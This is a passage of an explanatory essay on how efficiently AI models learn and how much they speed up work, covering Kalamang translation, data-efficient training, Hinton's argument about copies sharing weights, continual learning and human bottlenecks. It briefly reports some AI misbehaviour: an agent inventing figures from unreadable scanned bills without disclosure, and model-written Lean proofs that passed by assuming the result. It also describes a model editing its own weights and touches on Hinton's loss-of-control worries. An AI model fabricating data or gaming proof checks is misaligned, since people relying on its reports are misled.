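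Evolution's contribution is harder to count. A model starts with random weights, whereas a newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, which could be regarded as earlier training. The genome is too small to hold much specific knowledge, as Zador pointed out, but it could hold very good rules for learning. How much this helps must depend on the skill. Most researchers regard speech as something that people evolved to learn. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent, as Saldaña Ulloa notes, for natural selection to have prepared the brain for it. Evolution therefore explains how a toddler picks up grammar better than it explains how a teenager learns from a textbook. Models also build on earlier learning, because engineers chose their design after many experiments with previous models, and the usual comparison leaves out the text that those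 models read.

Models also acquire far more knowledge than any child. A thirteen-year-old usually speaks one or two languages and knows some school subjects, while Llama 3 can answer questions about law, medicine and programming in several languages. Dividing the number of words in its training text by the number a child encounters therefore doesn't show how much text it would need to match one child. The BabyLM results come closer to showing this, and they differ by subject. Training on 100 million words brings a model near human level on common points of grammar but barely above guessing on everyday knowledge of the world, much of which children get from sources other than words.

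### Learning a language from one book

All these comparisons concern training, but a trained model can also learn from its context. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues created a test in which a person and a model could learn from the same material. They chose Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in western New Guinea and almost no presence on the web. *Cartridges* (2025) lists the main materials as a grammar book, a word list and 375 sentences with translations.

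The test uses a score called chrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with a correct one. Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, give the results for translating English into Kalamang:

| Translator | Score |
|---|---|
| Best model in 2023, with selected parts of the material | 45.8 |
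| A linguist with the same references | 57.0 |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, with the whole book | 59.1 |

The book contains about 99,000 words, so reading it once at average speed takes about seven hours, before any study or translation. A model can process a text of that length within a minute or two. Gemini and the linguist learned from the same book, so Gemini was much faster without having more new material to learn from. But neither was a beginner, since the linguist had years of training and Gemini had been trained on an enormous amount of other text.

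The human score is also shaky. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out that each test set had only 50 short, easy sentences and that the linguist could have learned from the test sentences while translating them. A two-point difference between one person and one model therefore means little, though it is fair to say that they did about equally well.

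Aycock and colleagues tested which part of the book helped by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller version of the model, the example sentences and word pairs separately from the grammar explanations. Their scores also take word order into account, so they aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

| Text in the context | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
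| Explanations, 81,000 words | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples, 18,000 words | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Most of the benefit came from the book's examples, which make up less than a fifth of it. The whole book gave better translations into Kalamang than the examples alone, but its extra vocabulary can account for that. Scores rose with the share of the test vocabulary that appeared in the context, and the explanations added nothing significant beyond this. After an hour of training on the examples alone, a small translation program did about as well into Kalamang as Gemini with the whole book.

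So Gemini probably didn't study the grammar the way a student would. Aycock's team note that people tend to learn this kind of task better when someone explains the examples, and they tentatively suggest that models learn differently. But the linguist always had the explanations, so the Kalamang test can't show how much explanations help a person.

Later work mostly supports the finding about examples. Shaw and colleagues tested models on Kanuri, a language with nearly 10 million speakers but few digital texts, using a scanned 373-page grammar that the models were unlikely to have seen. Translated sentences again helped most. The grammar alone helped, but not enough to produce good translations. The models were better at conveying meaning than at writing natural Kanuri.

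Other researchers made up languages to control the grammar. *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (2025) disguised French and Latin with a cipher. Here, models did learn something from descriptions of the grammar, and training with step-by-step reasoning improved this considerably, though less so for complicated constructions. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) used artificial languages with grammars of different sizes. Accuracy fell markedly as the grammar and sentences got longer. The models often picked the wrong word, made one up or left the original untranslated.

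Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, tried to teach a small model, Qwen3-4B, the general skill of translating an unfamiliar language from reference material. They gave it a few dictionary entries and translated sentences, sometimes with passages from a grammar, and rewarded it for good translations. Its average score on five languages it had not practised, including Kalamang, rose from 18 to 27. Training the same model to imitate correct translations worked better on the practice languages but lowered its score on the new ones to 9.

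That is a modest machine form of learning to learn, which Frank suggests as one reason children's learning accelerates. His finding that models' learning doesn't accelerate applies to small models in ordinary training, and doesn't rule out that a model could get better at learning from its context. The scores on new languages were low, but the model was much smaller than Gemini and saw only short extracts for each sentence.

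### Getting more from less text

Developers have a practical reason to want better sample efficiency. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), the computation they use for training has been growing about fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web has been growing only about 3% a year. The simplest remedy is to reuse text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, but the gains from further passes faded quickly.

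After too many passes over the same text, a model starts to memorize it and gets worse at predicting anything else, a problem called overfitting. *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a Stanford paper, studied how to avoid this with 200 million tokens, or about one and a half childhoods of words. The researchers first strengthened weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small and so makes memorizing harder. For their largest models, the best setting was more than thirty times the usual one. They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns, so the average predicts better than any single model in the group. Three small models together did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

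Kim and colleagues estimate that combining these methods would let a model do as well with 5.17 times less text. This figure is an extrapolation to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, so nobody can build such a system. They did compress a group of eight models into one while keeping 83% of the benefit. When they applied the method to an existing model that was learning mathematics, a group of models using 4 billion tokens did better than the usual method with 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold improvement.

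In March 2026, qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* reported that a group of models with 18 billion weights in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on a billion. The 100 million tokens are about 75 million words, fewer than the usual estimate for one childhood.

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, the Stanford team (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) again started with 200 million tokens from the web, but had another model rewrite the text. When a version of Llama 3 rephrased each document 32 times, the model in training did as well as it would have with 1.48 times as much original text. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised this to 1.64 times. Inserting explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next worked best, at 1.80 times. These gains came on top of strong weight decay, and averaging several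 models improved the results further.

The rewriting model had learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so some of its knowledge may have reached the new model through the rephrased text. Kim and colleagues think this doesn't explain the whole gain. They also think a model could eventually rewrite its own training text, but they lacked the resources to test that at a useful scale.

All of these methods use more computation to make up for having less text, much as EfficientZero used more computation to learn Atari games from less play. Training a group of ten models takes about ten times as much computation as training one of them, and even more if each model goes through the text many times. The experiments were also small, and Kim and colleagues have projected, but not shown, that the savings would persist with more text. If a tenfold saving did carry over to a model like Llama 3, the model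 would still need 1.5 trillion tokens, or about as many words as 11,000 children encounter growing up.

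## Copying what one machine has learned to another: Hinton's argument since 2022

Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens using up to 16,000 chips, which processed different parts of the text at the same time and kept combining what they learned. People can't pool their learning like this. In 2023 that difference helped convince Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, that AI might soon surpass people. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks.

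### Mortal and immortal computation

Hinton came to this view while trying to make computers work more like brains. Digital computers keep software separate from hardware, so the same network can run on any suitable machine, but this requires precisely made chips and a lot of energy. An analog computer does arithmetic with continuous quantities such as voltages, which takes far less energy. But no two analog chips behave exactly alike, so a network that learns on one chip comes to depend on that chip's quirks, and its weights would be of little use on another.

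Hinton calls this mortal computation because, as *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) explains, the knowledge disappears when the hardware fails. Digital computation is immortal in the sense that someone who has saved the weights can run the same network on new machines even if all the old ones are destroyed.

Mortal computers need an alternative to backpropagation, the standard learning method. Backpropagation sends the error backwards through the network's layers and uses calculus to work out how each weight should change. According to *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023), the method requires perfect knowledge of what the network computed on the way forward, which nobody has for an analog chip with its own quirks. In November 2022 Hinton proposed the Forward-Forward algorithm instead. The network processes real and fake examples, and each layer adjusts its own weights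 to respond strongly to the real ones and weakly to the fake ones.

The knowledge in such a machine still has to be transferred before the hardware fails. A newer machine could learn to imitate the older one's outputs, but in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* Hinton (2023) calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process". Digital machines can avoid it by copying the weights from one machine to another.

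### Hinton's change of view

In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, Hinton recalls that he had always believed making AI more like the brain would make it smarter. His work on analog hardware at Google changed his mind. In a June 2025 podcast transcribed by The Singju Post, he described "a eureka month or two" in which he realized how much better digital systems are at sharing information. ChatGPT had just come out, and he had seen PaLM, a Google model, explain why a joke was funny.

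Hinton left Google in May 2023, partly to speak freely about the risks. Taylor (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, quotes him comparing digital copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them has learned. He said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. Bostrom had listed copying and shared memories among the advantages of digital minds nine years earlier, but Hinton was speaking as someone who had helped to invent the technology and had thought that superintelligence was a long way off. In the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he said he wished he had worried sooner. He guessed that there was a 50% chance of AI smarter than people within four to nineteen years.

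He has kept the argument since then, though his optimism has varied. In the 2025 podcast he said that keeping control might be hopeless but that it would be crazy not to try. By June 2026 he was more optimistic than a year or two before about designing AI that cares about people, according to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. In November he told The Guardian that an AI "Chernobyl", such as a worldwide blackout or a week-long collapse of the payment system, could come that year or the next. 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) reports that he hopes people would recover from it and political leaders would come to their senses.

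The argument about sharing supports only part of this worry. It explains how a model could come to know more than any person, but not whether the model would want control or whether people could stop it. Hinton's answer to the last question relies on the observation that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. The only good exception he knows is a baby controlling its mother.

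### How copies pool what they learn

The mechanism has four steps, which training repeats about a million times for a large model:

1. All copies start with the same weights.
2. Each copy reads different text and calculates how it would change every weight to predict that text better.
3. The copies exchange these proposed changes and average them.
4. Every copy applies the average, so all of them have the same weights again.

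If one weight is 2.4 and three copies calculate changes of +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1, the average change is +0.1, so the weight becomes 2.5 in all three copies.

OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가*, a Korean critique of Hinton, asks how copies could resolve conflicts when one copy's learning would raise a weight and another's would lower it. In training, averaging the changes works well enough to have produced every large language model. It works less well when each change is right for a different setting. For example, if one company wants formal letters and another wants chatty ones, the average may suit neither company.

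Averaging the changes from a thousand copies gives the same result, apart from rounding, as having one machine read all the text before making a single change. So pooling shortens training time but doesn't reduce the amount of experience the model needs. It also doesn't spread every lesson as well as Hinton's 10,000 people do. If one copy in 10,000 reads about a new discovery and computes an increase of 0.3 to a weight, while the others compute no change, the average change is 0.00003. Engineers can make up for some of this by taking larger steps, but a model usually has to see a fact many times to learn it reliably.

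### The size of the advantage

Hinton says that a sentence holds perhaps 100 bits and that copies with a trillion weights exchange about a trillion bits. By these figures, one exchange carries as much information as ten billion sentences. A person speaking at ten bits per second would need about 3,200 years to convey that much. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, which would raise the figure to 160 billion sentences. Hinton has given very different figures. In June 2025 he said on the podcast that digital systems were billions of times better at sharing information, but the abstract of a lecture that month, posted on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, gives the figure as millions.

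These ratios measure how much data the copies send, not how much they learn. A copy that has read a single sentence still sends a change for every weight, so it sends as many bits as one that has read a library.

In *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small models on invented facts and found that the models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. If this holds for larger models, one with a trillion weights can store about 2 trillion bits. If it learned that much over a million updates, it would gain, as a rough estimate, an average of 2 million bits per update.

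| What one exchange contains | Bits | Equivalent in 100-bit sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One bit per weight, as Hinton counts | 1 trillion | 10 billion |
| Sixteen bits per weight | 16 trillion | 160 billion |
| New knowledge, on average | at most 2 million | 20,000 |

An experiment at Google DeepMind also suggests that most of the traffic between machines is unnecessary. For *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues had eight groups of machines train separately for long stretches before combining their changes. The groups communicated 500 times less than usual, and the resulting model was about as good.

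Even 20,000 sentences every few seconds is far more than any teacher can convey. The comparison understates what teaching can do, since a textbook can reach a million students and a good sentence builds on what the listener already knows. But each student still has to study the book, while the copies receive the finished changes to their weights and don't have to repeat each other's reading.

### Slow learners, shared errors and hardware

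Hinton's comparison assumes that each of the 10,000 copies learns as much from an experience as a person would. If each copy learns only a fraction s as much, n copies that share everything they learn would learn n × s times as fast as one person. AlphaGo Zero needed 134 times as many games as a professional, and at that rate 10,000 copies would learn about 75 times as fast as one person. If Patel is right that models are a millionth as sample efficient as people during training, 10,000 copies would learn at a hundredth of one person's speed.

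Hinton accepts that brains may learn more from each experience than AI models do. In a StarTalk interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he said that a person has about 100 trillion connections but lives for only two or three billion seconds, while a large model has around a trillion connections and thousands of times more experience. He said backpropagation is very good at packing a lot of experience into few connections, but the brain has the opposite problem of little experience and many connections, which is one reason to think it learns in some other way.

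Copies also share their mistakes. The trick that beat KataGo with a ring of stones works against every copy of the same version. If two reviewers each miss 5% of the errors in a document, only 0.25% get past both when their lapses are independent, but 5% do when the reviewers are copies that overlook the same errors. Even different models make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

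Bad lessons can spread in the same way. Hinton describes an experiment in which researchers took a model that was good at mathematics and trained it to give wrong answers, and it began to answer other questions wrongly too. If a developer distributed the weights of such a model, every copy would do the same. A correction would reach every copy just as quickly, whereas schools can't correct all their graduates at once.

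Each copy also needs enough hardware to hold its weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which fills the memory of 25 Nvidia H100 chips. Those chips draw 17.5 kilowatts, as much as 875 human brains, though one set of chips can serve many users at once. Sending the weights over a single 400-gigabit-per-second link takes 40 seconds.

### What happens after release

Hinton's account describes how developers train models, but it doesn't apply to most chatbots in use. OhmyNews objects that talk of instant sharing misleads the public, because a released language model doesn't learn from its conversations in real time. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has them only in its context, and its weights stay the same until the developer releases a new version. The article also objects, correctly, that copies on different hardware don't compute exactly the same results,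 but the differences are too small to disrupt training.

Some products come close to what Hinton describes. *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction* (2018), by Andrew Hard and colleagues at Google, describes a keyboard that learns to suggest the next word. Phones calculate changes to the model's weights from what their owners type, and a server averages the changes and sends out the new model. That model had only about 1.4 million weights. In September 2025 the coding company Cursor said it was releasing new versions of its autocomplete model several times a day, each trained on how users had responded to the last one. Cursor needed one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next.

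Both products learn a narrow task from a clear signal, since the user either accepts the suggestion or doesn't. An assistant that drafts contracts may get no signal for years about whether a clause was a mistake.

### Why new lessons damage old ones

Continual learning means that a system keeps improving from its work without losing earlier skills. Catastrophic forgetting makes this difficult. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers, and showed that it forgot these sums when they then taught it to add two.

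A network with two weights shows why. It multiplies its first input by weight u and its second by weight v, then adds the results. For task A, the inputs 1 and 1 should give 2, and u = 1, v = 1 does this. For task B, the inputs 1 and 0 should give 3. Training on B alone raises u to 3 and leaves v at 1, because v has no effect when the second input is 0. The network now outputs 4 on task A instead of 2, although u = 3 and v = −1 would have solved both tasks.

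The most direct remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. Another is to protect the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017), James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind did this by minimizing

error on the new task + λ Σ F (w − w<sub>old</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

where F measures how important a weight was for the old task and λ sets how strongly to protect it. The more important the weight, the more it costs to move it. This slows forgetting, but too much protection leaves little room for anything new.

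Continual learning methods already help in industry. Bosch introduced 25 product configurations over five years and couldn't keep all the sensor data from its machines. Feuerriegel (2026) reports in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* that these methods predicted when machines would need maintenance better than ordinary further training did, and cut cost-related measures by more than 40% relative to the alternatives. However, predicting the maintenance needs of known machines is a much narrower problem than learning an office job.

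Networks can also lose the ability to learn anything new. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues found that standard networks learned less and less over a long series of tasks. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few little-used units to random values. Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method. The company aims to build a system with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts.

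### Patel's case about AI workers

In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel argued that the lack of continual learning was the main thing holding AI workers back. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to edit transcripts and pick out clips for his podcast. The models were decent at these tasks from the start but didn't get better at them. A human editor might start worse but would learn what the audience likes and notice small ways to improve.

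Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play from the notes without ever having touched the instrument. Patel thinks no set of notes would be good enough.

Mirtaheri's team showed in their experiment with a small model that notes can work better than the comparison implies. But the runs were short, while an employee may build up judgment over years.

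Patel also wrote that if copies could learn in different jobs throughout the economy and combine what they learned, they might quickly amount to a superintelligence, even without further advances in algorithms. This is Hinton's argument applied to work, and it has the same limits. Much of what an employee learns concerns one office, such as which manager wants to see a draft early, and is either useless elsewhere or too confidential to share.

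### The methods in late 2026

Notes and memory files remain the simplest way to carry lessons from one task to the next. Any copy can read them right away, and people can inspect and correct them. But each copy has to reread them for each task.

Periodic retraining puts new knowledge into a model's weights. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Georgia Tech have developed a cheaper version called Synapse. They invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, including elections and disasters, so that no model could have already learned the answers. They used a separate language model to turn the events into news articles and practice questions, then trained existing models on these. Llama 3.1 then answered 74% of questions correctly, compared with 63% for one of the best alternatives to Synapse, and Gemma 3 reached 79% against 54%. The updated models were sometimes worse at recalling exact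 figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and looking these up in a database still worked better.

The newest approach is to have a model edit weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes two experiments from November. In one, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a small edit probably brought out skills the smaller model already had. In the other, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other universities gave a model with 27 billion weights access to its own weights and to graded practice problems. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

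In those eight sessions, the model withdrew five of its edits and submitted three. Three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves with their edits. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another as a worker's experience does. The Illinois team nevertheless wants a person to approve every model produced this way.

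## How much faster work gets done, and where people are the slow part, 2024 to 2026

If a person has to approve every edit a model makes to its own weights, the approval may take longer than the edit. People can also be the slow part of any other job they share with AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagined millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

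He took this range from the systems of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. The figures are about right for a 500-word page, which an average person reads in about two minutes and an average typist types in about ten. The models were therefore some 60 times faster at reading and 30 times faster at writing.

Amodei didn't expect everything to speed up that much. He listed five things that would hold the copies back:

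- The outside world has its own pace. Cells take days to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints, such as laws, the rules for clinical trials and their own habits.
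- Physical laws set limits that no amount of intelligence can change.

He thought clever researchers would get around some of these in time, for example by finding a cell-culture test to replace an animal experiment. He predicted that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

### When part of a project can't go faster

Amdahl's law, which also sets the limit on a fast mind that has to wait, shows what such obstacles do to a whole project:

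S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that AI can speed up, s is how many times faster that share goes, and S is the speed-up of the whole. If a fifth of a project can't go faster, p is 0.8. Doing the rest ten times faster then makes S equal to 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Even if the rest took no time, the whole project would go only five times faster.

| Share that can't speed up | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
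|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Amodei predicts a tenfold speed-up in biology. If AI works at 100 times human speed, at least 91% of the work would have to speed up by that much, which seems like a lot for a field that spends so much time waiting for cells, animals and patients.

But the law assumes the list of steps stays the same, and a better researcher might need three experiments where others need ten. Amodei's case rests mostly on this. He thinks a few new tools and techniques, perhaps one major discovery a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial system behind the gene-editing method CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. With many more talented researchers, he argues, such discoveries could come ten times as often.

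The law also applies to one project at a time. A laboratory with enough equipment can run a hundred month-long experiments at the same time. Each still takes a month, but the laboratory gets a hundred times as many results per month.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, had raised a more basic objection in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thinking about it. He was criticizing a scenario much like Yudkowsky's story, in which an AI solves protein folding in a few hours and orders the proteins by mail. Kelly argued that nobody could work out how cells age by reading everything ever published, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Getting them requires experiments on living things, which "take calendar time". He added that even physicists a thousand times smarter would learn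 nothing new without a particle collider.

Protein folding has since given each side some support. DeepMind's AlphaFold can often predict a protein's shape within minutes, but it learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over about fifty years. Kelly's objection has little force in mathematics, where nobody has to wait for cells to grow. That is probably one reason so many of AI's most striking results in 2026 came from mathematics and cryptography.

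### How fast models write and agents work

Erdil estimated that a typical model in 2024 wrote 50 tokens per second, which is about 44 times as fast as people typically type. Amodei noted that bigger models slow output and better chips speed it up, and that the two effects had roughly cancelled out. The blogger Zvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 writes up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, and that customers can pay double to make it another 2.5 times faster.

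The time an AI agent takes to finish a job depends not only on how fast it writes but also on how long it spends reasoning, waiting for programs to run and redoing steps that went wrong. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) timed whole jobs. They created 16 office tasks, from checking attendance records to designing a logo, and gave each one to three freelancers and four AI agents. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, compared with $0.94 and $2.39 for the two agents whose costs the researchers could estimate.

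However, the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. One agent couldn't read some scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered a spreadsheet without saying so. The study used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones fail less often. But a comparison of completed tasks always leaves out the time people spend finding the failures.

In one experiment, a person found the right files, a step on which an agent had got stuck, and the agent then did the analysis. The job took 68.7% less time than it took a person working alone. That is 3.2 times as fast, compared with 8.5 times for the average agent. By Amdahl's law, an agent of average speed would produce this result if the person did about 22% of the work.

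Agents do worse against people on open-ended research. The research group METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) compared agents with people on a project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people needed roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each further 1% improvement in speed. Six AI models could spend up to $10,000 per run, enough to pay people for a 4% improvement at that rate. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved about 1% and 1.5%. The human figure is very uncertain, and stronger models have come out since. Two older models also seemed to make progress, but careful checking showed that their gains were random noise.

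### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known chart shows the "time horizons" of AI models. To make it, METR times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks and tests models on the same tasks. Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, and a model's 50% time horizon is how long a task takes people when the model succeeds at it half the time. METR (2026) explains that the horizon measures how much human labor a model can replace, though people often take it to show how long an AI can work on its own. It adds that models are usually much faster than people when they succeed. A model with a 12-hour horizon might therefore need only one hour for a task that takes a person 12 hours.

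In its January update, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. The journalist Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview then completed some tasks that take skilled people about 16 hours.

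The estimates of long horizons are rough. METR's range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, and in the January version of the test, METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the human times are probably too long, because the people timed know less about each task than someone who does such work every day.

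In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI to argue that agents manage much shorter tasks in real jobs than in METR's tests. Inside OpenAI, the length of the tasks that agents could do with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most real work lacks, so Naam's figures are probably the better guide to how much faster a company gets its work done.

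A 50% success rate also leaves a lot for people to do. Suppose a task takes a person 16 hours, an agent attempts it in one hour, and the person needs two hours to check the result. If the result is wrong, which happens half the time, the person does the task by hand. The average time is then 1 + 2 + 0.5 × 16 = 11 hours, so an agent that works 16 times as fast makes the job only about 1.5 times as fast. An agent that took no time would save just one more hour. Raising the success rate to 90% would cut the average to 4.6 hours.

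### Sixty hours on HAWK and 21 hours on DNA

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers couldn't forge. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves its key strength. Each extra bit of key strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits would make an attack 2<sup>64</sup> (about 18 billion billion) times easier.

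The model needed 60 hours. HAWK had been under review for two years, about 290 times as long, but nobody knows how many hours experts spent trying to break it. Many copies of the model probably worked at once during the 60 hours. The tokens cost about $100,000, which at Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million would buy 2.5 billion tokens of output, or about 11,600 per second. Mythos Preview may have cost several times as much per token, but even then one copy could hardly have written them all. The other possibility is that much of the money paid for the model to reread a great deal of text.

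The researcher also kept the model from settling for easy results, writing in one prompt, "we want proper research to find genuinely hard findings" (quoted by the programmer Willison, 2026). HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). They may have seen the attack earlier, but specialists can often check an attack on a cipher much faster than they could find it.

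The second case relied more on parallel copies. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. That is about 20,000 agent-hours, or ten working years of 2,000 hours each. It would equal ten years of a biologist's work only if an agent got as much done in an hour as a biologist. An agent can read far more in an hour than a person can, but it gets nothing done while waiting for a database.

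People dispute how much of the discovery was made in those 21 hours. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported that he didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't read them.

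If people chose where to look, the comparison should also include the time they spent learning where to look. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does. Finding out probably takes laboratory work, the kind of delay Kelly described.

### 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. At three hours per manuscript, all 722 would take about 2,200 hours, and OpenAI could run them at the same time. But the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. If the failures took as long as the successes, the total was about 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per problem fully or partly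 solved.

People need much longer to check these manuscripts. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts usually take months or years to accept a major result, but most of that time is waiting. Nobody has measured how many working hours it takes to check these manuscripts, so the table shows three assumptions.

| Expert time per manuscript | Hours for all 722 | Working years |
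|---|---|---|
| One day (8 hours) | 5,776 | 3 |
| One week (40 hours) | 28,880 | 14 |
| One month (160 hours) | 115,520 | 58 |

If each manuscript takes one mathematician a week, 722 mathematicians could finish them all in a week. In practice, only a few people understand any one of these problems, and they have other work. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant. Another mathematician was overwhelmed just going through the list of summaries, which ran to about 40 pages.

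Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, one because of a sign error and the other two because they relied on the first, and it revised fourteen more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about the more than half that no computer has checked.

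### What a proof checker does

To have a computer check a proof, someone first has to write it as code in a language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones by the rules of logic. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that if a model's proof passes and contains no unproved assumptions, it can be wrong only if the kernel is wrong, so nobody has to trust the model. In one audit, 19 of 44 model-written proofs that had passed used a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result. Lean can list every assumption in a proof, so people can easily catch this.

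Translating the proofs on one page of an undergraduate textbook into code used to take a working week, according to a 2005 estimate quoted by Cook (2026) in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. AI has made this much faster. OpenAI's model found its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about equations for fluid flow, in about 88 hours, and formalizing and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A startup's agents turned the Stacks Project, a reference work of 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of checked code, according to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. At a week per page, that would have taken one person about 150 years.

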